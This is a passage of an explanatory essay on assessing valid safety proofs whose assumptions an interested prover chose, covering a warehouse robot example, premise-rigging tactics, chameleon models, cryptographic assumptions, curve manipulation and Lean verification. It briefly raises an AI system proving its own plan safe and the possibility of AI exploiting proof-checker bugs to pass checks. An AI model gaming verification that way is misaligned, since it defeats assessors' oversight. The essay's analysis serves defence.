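# Judging a Valid Safety Proof Whose Assumptions Were Chosen by an Interested Party

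## What a valid proof settles and what it leaves open

A safety proof is a mathematical argument that a system will never do a specific harmful thing, for instance that a robot will never drive into a person or that an eavesdropper can never read an encrypted message. Computer scientists have worked on proofs about programs since the late 1960s and have since applied the methods to compilers, operating systems and computer hardware. More recent proposals, called guaranteed-safe AI, would require such proofs about AI systems. A proof is appealing because it covers every case its assumptions allow, whereas a test covers only the cases somebody tried.

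The party that supplies a safety proof often gains if people believe it. A manufacturer sells more robots, and an AI system that proves its own plan safe gets to carry it out. Such a party is an interested prover, and the assessor is whoever must decide whether to rely on the proof, such as a regulator, customer or insurer. Even if the assessor's own experts check every step of the proof and find no mistake, they still don't know whether the assumptions the interested prover chose are true.

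### Validity and soundness

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives an example of a valid but unsound argument: every toaster is made of gold, and anything made of gold can travel through time, so every toaster can travel through time.

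The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a caution that works in the prover's favor, which is that an unsound argument can still have a true conclusion. An assessor who finds a false premise in a safety proof has learned that the proof gives no support to the claim of safety. That is some way short of learning that the system is dangerous. (Mathematical logicians also use "sound" of a whole system of rules, one that never proves anything it shouldn't. Programmers have this sense in mind when they speak of a "soundness bug" in proof-checking software, a fault that lets a false proof through.)

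Write Γ for the premise set, meaning everything the proof takes for granted, and φ for the conclusion. A proof establishes that φ follows from Γ, in symbols Γ ⊨ φ: in every possible situation where all of Γ is true, φ is true too. Whether the actual world is one of those situations is a separate matter. If Γ consists of the premises γ₁ to γₙ, one can write the same result as a single sentence that holds with no premises at all:

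(γ₁ and γ₂ and … and γₙ) → φ

So the full theorem is always "if Γ, then φ", and "we have proved the robot safe" is shorthand that drops the "if".

The logician Jon Barwise pointed out in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989) that the theorems of applied mathematics are true if their axioms are, and that there is usually no way to prove the axioms true. One can sometimes derive a premise from deeper ones, such as a braking rate from tire grip and the weight of the load. But then grip and load become the premises, and eventually someone has to measure something. Barwise called mistaking a mathematical model for the thing it models the Fallacy of Identification. He thought it natural enough for mathematicians to treat the two as the same while they work, provided they distinguish them again once the proof is finished.

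### The warehouse robot

A company that makes a warehouse robot wants to prove that the robot never hits a person while moving. The robot travels at 2 m/s. It sees 2 m ahead, takes 0.2 s to react when a person comes into view, and then brakes at 2 m/s². It covers 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 m during the reaction time. Braking takes another 2²/(2 × 2) = 1 m and 2/2 = 1 s. The robot therefore stops in 1.4 m and 1.2 s.

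If the person stands still, 0.6 m remains between them. If the person walks straight toward the robot at w meters per second, they cover 1.2w meters before it has stopped, and the gap at that moment is

2 − 1.4 − 1.2w = 0.6 − 1.2w meters.

The gap only shrinks until then, so if it is still at least zero at that point, the robot hit nobody on the way. This condition holds exactly when w is at most 0.5 m/s. At 0.5 m/s, the robot and the person meet just as the robot stops, which the words "while moving" allow. So the company adds the premise that people approach at no more than 0.5 m/s, and it has a valid proof.

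A normal walking pace is closer to 1.5 m/s. At that speed the robot would need to see 3.2 m ahead, but it sees only 2 m. It hits the person about 0.6 s after they come into view, while still moving at nearly 1.2 m/s. Every step of the proof is valid, but one premise is false for people walking at a normal pace.

Even this small proof rests on several kinds of premise:

- Axioms, the basic principles of logic and mathematics. Here they are those behind ordinary arithmetic and a little mechanics, and nobody will dispute them.
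- Definitions, which fix what the words mean. Does a person "hit" the robot if a sleeve brushes its side? The specification, the formal statement of the property at issue, is φ itself and not a premise, but it means whatever the definitions make it mean.
- A world model, the mathematical description of how the robot's surroundings behave and respond to it. The braking rate on this floor belongs here, and so does the 0.5 m/s.
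- A threat model, the assumed goals, access and abilities of an attacker. The company wrote none, which amounts to assuming that nobody tampers with the camera.
- Trusted components, parts that the proof relies on without proving anything about them, such as the camera, the brake controller and any software that checked the proof.

Premises that nobody wrote down belong to Γ just as much as the written ones.

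### What an omitted fact can do

Deduction is monotonic, meaning that adding premises to a valid argument never makes it invalid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) states that if φ follows from a set of premises Γ, then φ also follows from Γ together with any further premises Γ′. This is because φ is true in every situation where all of Γ is true, including those where all of Γ′ is true as well.

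Disclosing a fact that an interested prover has withheld, even the most damaging one, could not make the proof invalid, which is very useful to an assessor. If we add to the robot proof the premise that somebody in this warehouse is walking toward the robot at 1.5 m/s, "the robot never hits a person while moving" still follows. This is because the premises now contradict each other, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, including that the robot does hit someone. The proof remains valid, but the new fact shows that it is not sound.

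Most everyday arguments are more fragile than a valid proof. Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird concludes that Tweety flies, then takes it back on hearing that Tweety is a penguin, though Tweety is still a bird. Philosophers call such arguments defeasible, meaning that further information can remove the support the premises give the conclusion. Suppose the company had offered no proof, only a record of a year's operation in which the robot hit nobody. If the assessor then learned that nobody had been in the aisles that year, the record would still be accurate, but it would no longer support the conclusion that the robot is safe around people.

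The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* explains the philosopher John Pollock's terms for what can go wrong here. The empty aisles are an undercutting defeater, a reason to doubt that the evidence bears on the conclusion in this case. Footage of a collision would be a rebutting defeater, a reason to believe the opposite. Courts have long faced this problem. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out in 1949 that a judge has to decide on an incomplete set of facts, the ones the two parties chose to present.

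If a proof is valid and its premises are true, its conclusion is true even if the prover hides facts of this sort. But the assessor needs grounds for believing the premises, and those grounds are nearly always defeasible. Suppose the company supports its 0.5 m/s premise with a survey in which observers timed two hundred people near the robots and saw none approach any faster. It doesn't mention that the observers stood only in the packing area, where everyone pushes a loaded cart. Nothing in the survey is false, but the missing fact undermines it as evidence for the premise, just as the empty aisles undermined the year's record as evidence. So the prover can still select what the assessor sees, both in choosing Γ and in making the case for it.

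The assessor is still better off with a proof than with only a track record. With a track record, the assessor has to consider whether anything at all about the robot could change the conclusion, and that question is open-ended. A proof narrows it to specific assumptions, such as whether the robot brakes at 2 m/s² on this floor with this load, and whether anyone here walks toward it faster than 0.5 m/s. Someone with a stopwatch could probably check these in a morning.

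This advantage depends on having the complete list of assumptions. Predictions about physical things also rely on what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a closed-world assumption, that nothing outside the modeled situation will interfere in time to make them wrong. For example, the company's proof does not account for forklifts.

### A proof whose premises the prover did not choose

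The trouble with the robot proof is that the company was free to pick Γ. In some proofs, the prover has almost no such freedom. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is about the zeta function, a function of complex numbers closely tied to the distribution of the primes. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part ½. On November 20, 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude.

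The proof is a formal proof. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, the mathematician Thomas Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This one is about 17 million lines long and is written in Lean, a language for writing mathematics in a form that a program called a proof checker can read to confirm that each step follows from the earlier ones.

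Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result but very little choice over the assumptions. A joint statement the next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that both the statement and the proof are correct. The formal statement comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, which human experts vet. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had reported on it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* the year before, when there was no proof to tailor it to. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's files is exactly Mathlib's. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the proof depends only on the three axioms that are standard in Lean. The proof needs no world model or threat model because the theorem doesn't involve a physical system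 or an adversary.

Lean relies on a small trusted program, the kernel, that every proof has to pass, and in 2026 AI models became good at finding bugs in it. Some people wondered whether an AI system might exploit such a bug instead of doing the mathematics. Joachim Breitner, who builds proof checkers, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not seen an AI agent try this unless somebody explicitly asked it to. He had also just written a checker with a formal proof of its own correctness, and it accepted the Riemann proof. So did several other checkers, written by different people in different programming languages. The proof that Breitner's checker is correct assumes set theory, but Anthropic had no part in choosing that assumption.

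People still had to read the statement, which is harder than it sounds. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog about mathematics in Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean accepts as a well-formed statement but that is plainly false, because Lean counts 0 among the natural numbers and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The Riemann statement nearly had a similar flaw. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib's version has an arbitrary one there. Loeffler's first draft did not exclude that point. Two other mathematicians, Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg, helped him see that if the arbitrary value had been 0, the formal "Riemann hypothesis" would have been trivially false. The value is about −0.977, so the clause that Mathlib now includes to exclude the point does not affect whether the statement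 is true. The people who caught the mistake had no stake in a particular proof.

The prover's freedom to choose the wording of a theorem varies, even within this one release. The release also contains three theorems about Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function. *The Twenty Lines*, published on the anonymous website Artificial Wasteland, notes that the wording of those three statements originated in the release. They therefore had to be checked separately, and Rubinstein published an explanation of why each one states what it should.

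The company Axiom's computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups is further along the scale. Axiom did not invent the theorem, which is famous, but the theorem's formal statement rests on some 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. In November 2026, Xena had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. The robot company wrote the statement, the definitions and the world model, as well as the proof.

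### What critics have long asked of program proofs

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which colleagues read the proof, retell it, use it and find errors. They thought nobody would do this for a program's verification, and reasonably said that no one would read a 20,000-line verification of a 300-line program. They also considered fully automatic verification out of the question, a view that has not held up well. People believe the Riemann proof without having read its 17 million lines, because many separate checkers accept it. The social process did take place, but it covered only the theorem's statement, which is about twenty lines long.

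De Millo and colleagues' worries about the specification have held up better. People's wishes for a program start out informal and a specification is formal, so the step between them cannot be a formal proof. They also wrote that proving a program against its specification has value only if people derived the two independently. In practice, when a program fails, its makers adjust either the program or the specification in light of the other, and the independent standard is lost. De Millo and colleagues blamed no one for this and thought it would be foolish to forbid it. Still, a company that lowers its assumed walking speed until the proof goes through has lost the independence of its premises in the same way.

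They also feared that the word "VERIFIED" would make people careless. The designers of Euclid, a programming language meant for verified programs, had made no special provision for handling errors, reasoning that verified programs shouldn't have any.

The philosopher James Fetzer (1988) went further in *Program verification*, arguing that a proof that guarantees a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility". He reasoned that an algorithm is a logical structure, so one can prove things about it, but a running program is part of a physical machine, and people can learn what a physical machine will do only from experience. Ten researchers, Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues (1989), responded furiously in *Editorial Process Verification*. They accused him of attacking a straw man, since the field did not promise an absolute guarantee. Fetzer answered that some of its founders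 had. He had a point, because Tony Hoare had written that one could in principle find out all the consequences of executing a program from its text by deduction alone.

Despite the insults, the two sides were fairly close on the logic. Both accepted that a proof about a machine has limits that come from the machine, but they disagreed about how much those limits matter. Barwise saw no special problem with computers. He held that a theorem about a model of a computer is as trustworthy as any other applied mathematics with similar evidence behind its model, and that models of computers are better than most. That seems right, though it applies better to models of the robot's control software than to models of the people in the aisles.

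In *Fetzer*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Peter Ladkin (2019) rebuts the claim that it is impossible to verify a real program running on real hardware. Ladkin takes verification to mean comparing the program with a specification. If the specification is logically equivalent to TRUE, every program meets it, and the proof takes one step. On this definition Fetzer is wrong, but an assessor would learn nothing about the program from such a proof.

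## How a prover can choose premises that deliver the wanted result

Every statement follows from itself. If the company wants to prove that "the robot never hits a person while moving", it can take that statement as its only premise. The conclusion then follows in one step, and any proof checker would accept the proof. An interested prover can therefore always find premises that yield the conclusion it wants, whatever the facts are. For the prover, the only drawback of this premise is that an assessor would notice that it restates the conclusion.

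The company can hide the conclusion slightly better by splitting it into two premises. It assumes that the robot moves only when nobody is in its way or about to be, and that a robot with nobody in its way hits nobody. The first premise contains everything the assessor wanted to know, though both sound like modest engineering remarks.

Let Δ be the facts that nobody disputes. The weakest premise a prover can add to Δ to derive φ is the conditional "if Δ, then φ", because any premise π that makes φ follow from Δ must imply that conditional. The company's 0.5 m/s premise is close to this minimum, because the robot hits anyone who walks straight at it faster than that.

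It is not a fault for premises to contain the conclusion, since the premises of every valid proof jointly do. The walking-speed premise is far better than the premise of the one-step proof, because somebody can check it with a stopwatch without already knowing whether the robot is safe. A prover who wants to mislead needs a premise that is hard to check or that nobody thinks to check.

### Six moves, tried on the robot

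The robot's safety proof fails at a normal walking speed of 1.5 m/s, but the company can still get a "proof of safety" in several ways without changing the robot.

The prover can strengthen an assumption about the environment, as it did by assuming that people walk at 0.5 m/s. More subtly, it can accept a walking speed of 1.5 m/s but assume that anyone approaching the robot stops within 0.4 s of coming into its view. They cover 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 m in that time, which is exactly the room the robot leaves, so the proof succeeds. An assessor who objected to the slow walking speed may now be satisfied, even though someone reading a packing list as they walk won't stop in 0.4 s.

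If the assessor asks for the missing threat model, the company can also choose an attacker that the robot is sure to withstand, such as one who can send any radio message but can't touch the machine. If the brake controller has no radio, the proof is easy. But in a warehouse, everybody can touch the machine. A piece of tape that cut the camera's view to 1.3 m would be enough to cause a collision, because the robot needs 1.4 m to stop even for a person standing still.

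A prover can get the wanted result from a true premise by replacing a worst case with an average. Suppose four out of five people who meet the robot are pushing carts toward it at 0.25 m/s, and the fifth is walking at 1.5 m/s. The average approach speed is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.5 m/s. From this the company can prove that the gap when the robot stops, 0.6 − 1.2w for approach speed w, is zero on average. But the average offsets the walker's shortfall of 1.2 m with the 0.3 m that each cart pusher has to spare, and the robot still hits one person in five. Averages are appropriate in some proofs. Cryptographers often assume only that a problem is hard for randomly drawn keys, which is reasonable when the user's own software draws the key and the attacker cannot influence the choice.

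Idealizing a component can have a large effect. If the company models the brakes as stopping the robot instantly and keeps the 0.2 s reaction time, the robot covers 0.4 m and the person 0.2w before the robot stops. The proof then holds for anyone approaching at up to 8 m/s, a sprint. An assessor checking assumptions about people could easily miss this one, because it is about brakes. On a dusty floor where the real brakes slow the robot at only 1 m/s², the robot needs 2.4 m to stop and hits a person who is standing still.

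A prover can get a similar result by setting several parameters a little generously. For example, the proof could assume a camera range of 2.4 m instead of 2 m, braking of 2.5 m/s² instead of 2 m/s², and a reaction time of 0.1 s instead of 0.2 s. The robot then stops in 1 m and 0.9 s, and the proof holds for people moving at up to (2.4 − 1)/0.9 ≈ 1.56 m/s, which covers normal walking. Each figure might come from a supplier's data sheet, and none looks outlandish, but together they triple the walking speed the proof covers.

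It matters whether the company controls the parameter or only asserts its value. If the company limits the robot's own speed to 1 m/s, the robot stops in 0.45 m and 0.7 s, and the proof holds for people approaching at up to 2.2 m/s. This is an honest repair, and finding such repairs is one of the best reasons to attempt a proof. The assessor only has to confirm that the limit is in the robot's software as well as in the premises.

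Finally, the company can leave the premises alone and weaken the conclusion while keeping its name. When the robot hits someone walking at a normal pace, the impact speed is just under 1.2 m/s, so the company can define a "collision" as contact at more than 1.2 m/s. It can then prove, and advertise, that the robot is collision-free among people walking at a normal pace. The company could defend this definition on the grounds that slower impacts injure people less, but an assessor would have to read it to find out that the robot still hits people.

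### Models that change color

Paul Pfleiderer, a finance scholar at Stanford, uses the term "theoretical cherry picking" for economists choosing a model's assumptions because they give the wanted result, much as people can choose data for the same reason. He regards a theoretical model as only an argument that certain conclusions follow from certain assumptions, so what he writes about models applies almost word for word to the robot proof.

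Foss (2014), in *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers*, quotes an account of how such models come to be misused. An economist, Q, builds a model in which a result X follows from assumptions that are not too absurd. Q may only want to explore what the assumptions imply. Other people then write "Q shows that X", leaving out the assumptions, and some readers begin to treat X as a plausible claim about the world. If a skeptic attacks the assumptions, X's supporters answer that all models have unrealistic assumptions, or that X is an empirical question and everyone has to take it seriously until the right tests have rejected it.

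Pfleiderer doesn't object to what he calls a bookshelf model, one that is logically correct and has earned a place on the shelf. A chameleon is a model that people offer as a guide to the real world even though its assumptions conflict with what we know. When someone challenges it, its supporters present it as a bookshelf model, then go back to using it as a guide once the challenge has passed. The robot company would be doing this if it advertised the robot as "proved safe", told a skeptical assessor that every theorem is conditional, and left the advertisement unchanged.

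His banking example concerns leverage, which is how much a bank funds itself with borrowed rather than shareholders' money. A bank funded 95% by debt is insolvent once its assets lose more than 5% of their value, so regulators want banks to borrow less. Some theorists have nevertheless built models in which very high leverage is optimal. In one such model, by DeAngelo and Stulz, people value bank debt because it is safe and easy to turn into cash, so banks benefit society by issuing a lot of it. The model leaves out taxes, deposit insurance, bonuses that reward risk-taking and the temptation to gamble with other people's money. It also lets banks arrange their assets to be perfectly safe, so none ever fails. Because bank failures are the main reason to limit leverage, the model gives no reason to limit it.

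DeAngelo and Stulz said openly what they had excluded and why. They wanted to show that high leverage could arise without any of the usual distortions, and a stripped-down model is a sensible way to do that. *Bank liquidity and equity* (2015) likewise accepts that a model need not match the world if the aim is only to prove that such a model exists. But it argues that the exercise "loses its innocence" when the theorists or industry lobbyists use the model to recommend policy without checking it against reality. Its example is the law firm Davis Polk, which eagerly took up DeAngelo and Stulz's model. In *Bank Leverage, Welfare, and Regulation*, Admati and Hellwig object that the case for high leverage depends critically on special and unrealistic assumptions.

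Pfleiderer's remedy is to pass a model through a "real world filter" before applying it. The user asks whether the model's assumptions fit what we already know, whether it omits something important, and whether the people in it do things that real people probably can't. Pfleiderer answers the obvious complaint that such judgments are subjective by saying that the filter is just a Bayesian prior, the credence one gives a claim before seeing new data (passage translated into Japanese by the economics blogger himaginary, 2014, in *カメレオン*). Nobody thinks that the height of male actors last year is as likely to determine this year's inflation as the actions of central banks, but somebody who refused to filter at all would have to start by treating the two as equally likely.

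Hatcher and Minford (2023), in *Chameleon models in economics*, disagree about when to reject a model with dubious assumptions. They think economists should test it rigorously against data wherever possible, rather than reject it in advance. Minford (2016), in *Testing macro models for policy use*, had already recommended a way to do this called indirect inference. Economists use the model to simulate the economy many times, summarize the simulated data with a simpler statistical description, and check whether the same description of the real data falls within the range the simulations produce. Minford reports that in small samples this method detects false models considerably more often than a popular alternative.

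They have a point, because a filter can reject good models. The robot proof treats a person as a point moving in a straight line. No real person is like that, but the assumption does little harm when someone is walking down a narrow aisle. The economist Paul Krugman, whom himaginary also quotes, thinks the right question is whether an assumption is realistic enough for its purpose.

For safety proofs, however, I expect the filter to matter more than Hatcher and Minford allow in macroeconomics. An economist can test a model on decades of existing figures, but a safety proof concludes that an accident never happens, and the decisive test of that is an accident. The assessor learns little from a month without one if fast walkers are rare. The assessor can test the premises instead, as with the stopwatch, but must first decide which look doubtful enough to be worth testing, and that decision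 is a filter. Where the assessor has no relevant knowledge, following Hatcher and Minford's advice is clearly better than guessing.

### Assumptions made to fit the scheme

In cryptography the assumptions are mathematical, so they can't be checked by physical measurement. Most security proofs are reductions, which show how to turn any successful attack on an encryption scheme into a method for solving some mathematical problem. If the problem is too hard for anyone to solve in practice, then the attack can't exist. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard, so their hardness is a premise of the proof.

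Koblitz and Menezes (2010), in *The brave new world of bodacious assumptions in cryptography*, warned that newcomers to the field would find "a menagerie of ornate and bizarre mathematical problems" instead of the few natural, well-studied problems they might expect. A cryptographer who can't prove a scheme secure by assuming a familiar problem is hard can define a new problem that resembles the scheme more closely, and assume that one is hard. At the extreme, the new problem is "break this scheme", and the proof is the one-step proof again. Less extreme cases are much harder to recognize, because only an expert can see that a page of algebra mostly restates the scheme.

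Goldwasser and Kalai (2015) raise the same concern in *Cryptographic Assumptions*. They hold that cryptographic schemes offer no guarantees without proofs, but that the proofs are only as good as their assumptions. They worry about a sharp increase in new assumptions, some of which are hard to separate from the schemes that use them. Their main principle is that a hardness assumption should be independent of the construction it supports.

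Goldwasser and Kalai's criteria build on cryptographer Moni Naor's earlier proposal that assumptions should be falsifiable, meaning that if one is false, somebody could demonstrate this efficiently. The two consider falsifiability too permissive on its own, because "this particular scheme is secure" can be falsifiable too. They prefer simple assumptions, either that no efficient algorithm can solve randomly drawn instances of a stated problem whose proposed solutions are easy to check, or that none can tell two stated kinds of random data apart. They also want an assumption to have substantial implications for the theory of computation, so that disproving it would teach people something important.

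The difficulty of factoring large numbers is an assumption of this kind. Mathematicians were interested in factoring long before anyone used it to encrypt messages, and anyone can check an answer by multiplying. Many people with no stake in a given scheme have therefore tried to factor such numbers quickly and failed, although a large enough quantum computer could do it. A newly invented assumption might be just as true, but an assessor has much less evidence for it. The robot company could apply the same principle by taking the walking speed it assumes from measurements that traffic engineers made for their own purposes.

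### Nothing up my sleeve

Even when an assumption has a standard form, the prover may be able to choose a number in it. Much of the internet's encryption uses elliptic curves, which here are equations of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, with arithmetic done modulo a large prime p. Two people who want to share a secret key both compute with points on the same curve. Their security depends on the premise that a certain problem is hard on that curve. The problem is known to be easy for some values of a, b and p, and standards exclude those values.

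Most users rely on a curve published by a central authority rather than choosing their own. *How to manipulate curve standards* (Bernstein, Chou and colleagues, 2015) considers an authority that wants to publish a weak curve and secretly knows of a weakness affecting a fraction ε of the curves everyone else believes are safe. Cryptographers had reason to take this idea seriously after Dual EC, a standard random-number generator that many of them believe contains a deliberate back door. The paper is written as a deadpan guide for the saboteur, named Jerry, and examines how much freedom Jerry has left once the public insists on a curve that looks as if nobody chose it.

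One common safeguard is to generate the curve from a seed with a hash function, so that nobody can choose a curve and work backward to a seed. The American standards agency NIST published curves with such seeds but didn't explain where the seeds came from. Jerry can still try one seed after another and publish the first that gives a weak curve. To show this without a real weakness, Bernstein and colleagues invented a fake one, calling a curve "vulnerable" if b, written in hexadecimal, begins with BADA55EC. About one curve in 2³², or four billion, has this property. With 41 graphics cards, they took under seven hours to find a 256-bit curve that had it and also passed the public security tests.

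The natural response is to forbid arbitrary seeds. Brainpool, a German consortium, took its seeds from the digits of the mathematical constant e. Cryptographers call such constants "nothing up my sleeve" numbers because nobody can have tampered with them. Brainpool then hashed the seed and counted upward until a curve passed the security tests, so the procedure appears to leave Jerry no choice of curve.

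But somebody had to choose the procedure. Bernstein and colleagues went through the decisions involved and implemented only options that Jerry could easily defend in public:

| Decision | Options implemented |
|---|---|
| Starting constant: 17 familiar ones such as π, e, √2 and cos(1), or their reciprocals | almost 34 |
| Where in the constant to start reading digits | slightly more than 2 |
| Whether to round the result or cut it off | about 1.5 |
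| Hash function | 10 |
| Size of the counter, and where to put it | 9 |
| Length of the input to the hash | 6 |
| Order of the bytes | 2 |
| How to get both a and b from the seed | 8 |

Some entries aren't whole numbers because different options sometimes give the same result. No single row is alarming, but the numbers multiply to about 2²⁰, or a million procedures. Letting Jerry also vary the prime, the shape of the curve and similar details would raise the total above 2³⁰, or a billion.

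This time the fake weakness was the string BADA55 appearing anywhere in the hexadecimal digits of a. The six-digit string has 123 possible positions among the 128 digits and matches at each with probability 1 in 2²⁴, so the chance is about 1 in 136,000 per curve. A million procedures should yield about eight successes, and the search found several. The one the researchers presented starts from cos(1), uses a state-of-the-art hash function at its highest security level, and is simpler than Brainpool's own procedure. Every decision in it has a respectable reason, and a reader could not tell from the procedure that the researchers had tried a million others.

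Bernstein and Lange (2016), in *Failures in NIST's ECC standards*, give the general formula. If each curve has an independent chance ε of being weak, a designer who can choose among N curves finds at least one weak curve with probability

1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ,

which is close to Nε as long as Nε is small. With a million curves and a one-in-a-million weakness, the probability is about 63%.

Bernstein and colleagues report that readers shown one tidy procedure typically notice a few kinds of flexibility and find it inconceivable that there could be a million alternatives. Readers could also suspect the team of generating a handful of curves, searching the digits for any amusing word, and pretending to have been looking for that word all along. To address this suspicion, the team published a second procedure, starting from the constant e, whose curve also contains the string BADA55.

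Some researchers proposed dropping the hash and the seed and taking the smallest coefficient that gives a secure curve. A group at Microsoft designed curves this way, and a later proposal based on them said that the selection process offered no opportunities for manipulation. The method does make Jerry's task harder, but the smallest coefficient depends on the prime, the form of the equation, and the definition of "secure", and the designers had given good arguments for many different choices. Bernstein and colleagues found that plausible variations of the procedure could produce hundreds of thousands of curves, enough for Jerry to target a weakness that affects one curve in a hundred thousand.

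The experiment shows that a systematic procedure with a reason for every step is weak evidence that the designer had no choice. None of this is evidence that anybody sabotaged the Brainpool or Microsoft curves. Containing the digits BADA55 doesn't make a curve easier to break, and if every curve that passes the public tests is secure, it makes no difference which one Jerry picks.

Bernstein and colleagues also found a discrepancy suggesting that people don't check such procedures closely. When they ran the procedure printed in the Brainpool standard, it produced the standard's own curves only at the largest size, 512 bits. A few years after the standard, Brainpool published a slightly different procedure that does produce them. The researchers found no mention of the discrepancy in Brainpool's documents, although the procedure was meant for anyone to run.

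The robot company had the same kind of freedom in its survey of walking speeds. It had to decide which warehouse to visit, which area to watch, which shift to observe, whether to include people pushing carts, how near the robot a person must be to count, and whether to report the maximum, the average or something in between. With four defensible answers to each question, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 possible surveys. The company needs only one that gives 0.5 m/s or less, and its report to the assessor would describe only that one.

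## Listing the premises, including the unwritten ones

An assessor can take a stopwatch to the 0.5 m/s premise only after learning that the proof contains it. The premises of a real safety proof may be scattered over a theorem, a software library, a build script and a hardware manual, and some may not be written anywhere. To recover the full premise set, an assessor can:

1. read the theorem's statement and every definition it uses;
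2. have the proof checker print the axioms the proof depends on;
3. list the code and hardware that the proof relies on but that nobody has proved anything about;
4. confirm that somebody actually runs the proofs, on the version of the system that people use;
5. compare the result with what the prover tells the public.

### Where a formal proof keeps its premises

Suppose the robot company writes its proof in Lean and assumes that nobody walks faster than 0.5 m/s. It can declare this as an axiom or state it as a condition in the theorem. It can also define a "person" as an object that moves at up to 0.5 m/s. The theorem can then say that the robot never hits a person while moving, with the speed limit appearing only in the definition.

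Lean's `#print axioms` command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including those inherited from earlier theorems. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the list should contain only Lean's three standard axioms. An entry called `sorryAx` means somebody left a gap in the proof or in a theorem it uses. Any other unfamiliar entry may be an axiom that the prover added.

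The command would expose the company's premise if the company had declared it as an axiom. If the company had put it in the theorem or in the definition of a person, the command would print the same three lines as it does for the Riemann hypothesis. The assessor has to find those versions by reading. (The command also can't show whether a theorem is empty, which takes separate tests.)

Definitions can contain serious errors. In *Who Verifies the Verifiers?*, Oechsner, Pereira and Scholl (2025) examined a machine-checked implementation of a zero-knowledge protocol, which is supposed to let one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. They found an attack that could convince an honest party of a false statement, which a faulty proof had supposedly ruled out. The formal definition of "zero knowledge" was also deficient, and the party being convinced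 could recover the secret. Pereira had helped write the original proof.

Checking the Riemann proof included checking the library its definitions came from, because an altered library file could have changed what the theorem meant without changing its wording. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, compiled all 175,187 modules and confirmed that the 8,322 Mathlib files were byte-identical to the official ones. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, an Anthropic product, so a very wary assessor would count that tool among the trusted components. The Lean and Mathlib communities reported that dozens of other people also compiled the proof and got the same exported file.

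The Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest proof attempts from malicious ones, and puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. For that category it recommends a tool called comparator. Somebody the assessor trusts writes a "challenge" file containing the theorem's statement without a proof. The prover then submits a proof, and comparator checks that the statement and all its definitions match the challenge, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the chosen proof checkers accept it. The robot company would then no longer choose the definition of "person". The assessor would still have to trust Lean's logic, comparator, the sandbox that isolates the prover's code, and the wording of the challenge, and assume that the checkers don't all share a bug.

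Understanding exactly what a theorem claims can take a long time. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, report that Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in formal verification, spent about a week understanding what the main theorem about the seL4 operating-system kernel claimed well enough to give two lectures on it.

### Premises nobody wrote down

Murray and van Oorschot compare a proof's list of assumptions to the fine print of an insurance policy, which people tend to read after something has gone wrong. But some premises aren't on the list, because they consist of things the model leaves out.

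Khakpour and colleagues proved that a program running on an ARM processor can't leak information to another program isolated from it. Their model describes what each instruction does to the processor's registers and memory, but it has no clock, so the proof assumes that an attacker can't measure time. The model also gives a fixed value to some results that ARM's manual calls UNKNOWN, which can vary from moment to moment on a real processor. A reader has to go through about 7,000 lines of definitions to discover this simplification.

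Murray and van Oorschot think the simplification is probably harmless for the theorem Khakpour's team proved. But somebody could use the same model to prove the false claim that an instruction with an UNKNOWN result always gives the same answer. So an assessor can't approve a model once and then accept every theorem about it.

An omission did matter in the case of the seL4 kernel. In 2012, after 3.5 person-years of work, Murray and others finished a proof that seL4 blocks unwanted flows of information between programs. They warned that the proof could miss a channel through hardware state that the kernel never reads. Within a month of their writing this, Anna Lyons found such a channel on the processor platform for which the team had verified seL4. The kernel failed to clear a piece of processor state when it switched programs, and the model didn't include that state because the kernel never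 used it.

The robot proof has the same kind of gap. Its model contains a robot, a person and a straight line between them, but no shelves. If someone steps out from behind a shelf 1 m ahead, the robot hits them even if they freeze at once, because it needs 1.4 m to stop. The company may never have thought about shelves. An assessor could find the omission by walking through the warehouse and checking whether each thing in it appears in the model. If something doesn't appear, the proof assumes that it makes no difference.

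Knowing who can make each premise true can help the assessor work through the list. Murray and van Oorschot distinguish conditions that the system's operator controls, expectations about attackers, and hypotheses about the domain, such as that hardware works as specified. A warehouse operator can keep the floor clean but can't control what a saboteur will try or how physics works. The assessor should ask whether operators have actually met the conditions they control. For example, the seL4 information-flow proof requires users to disable device interrupts, the signals that make a processor pause to handle a device, and it gives no assurance to anyone who leaves them on.

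### The libcrux dispute

The verification boundary is the line between what has been proved and what is trusted without proof. In 2026, a bitter public argument broke out over where that line lay in libcrux, a cryptographic library written in Rust by the company Cryspen. The library includes ML-KEM, a method of agreeing on a secret key, and ML-DSA, a method of signing messages. Both are meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

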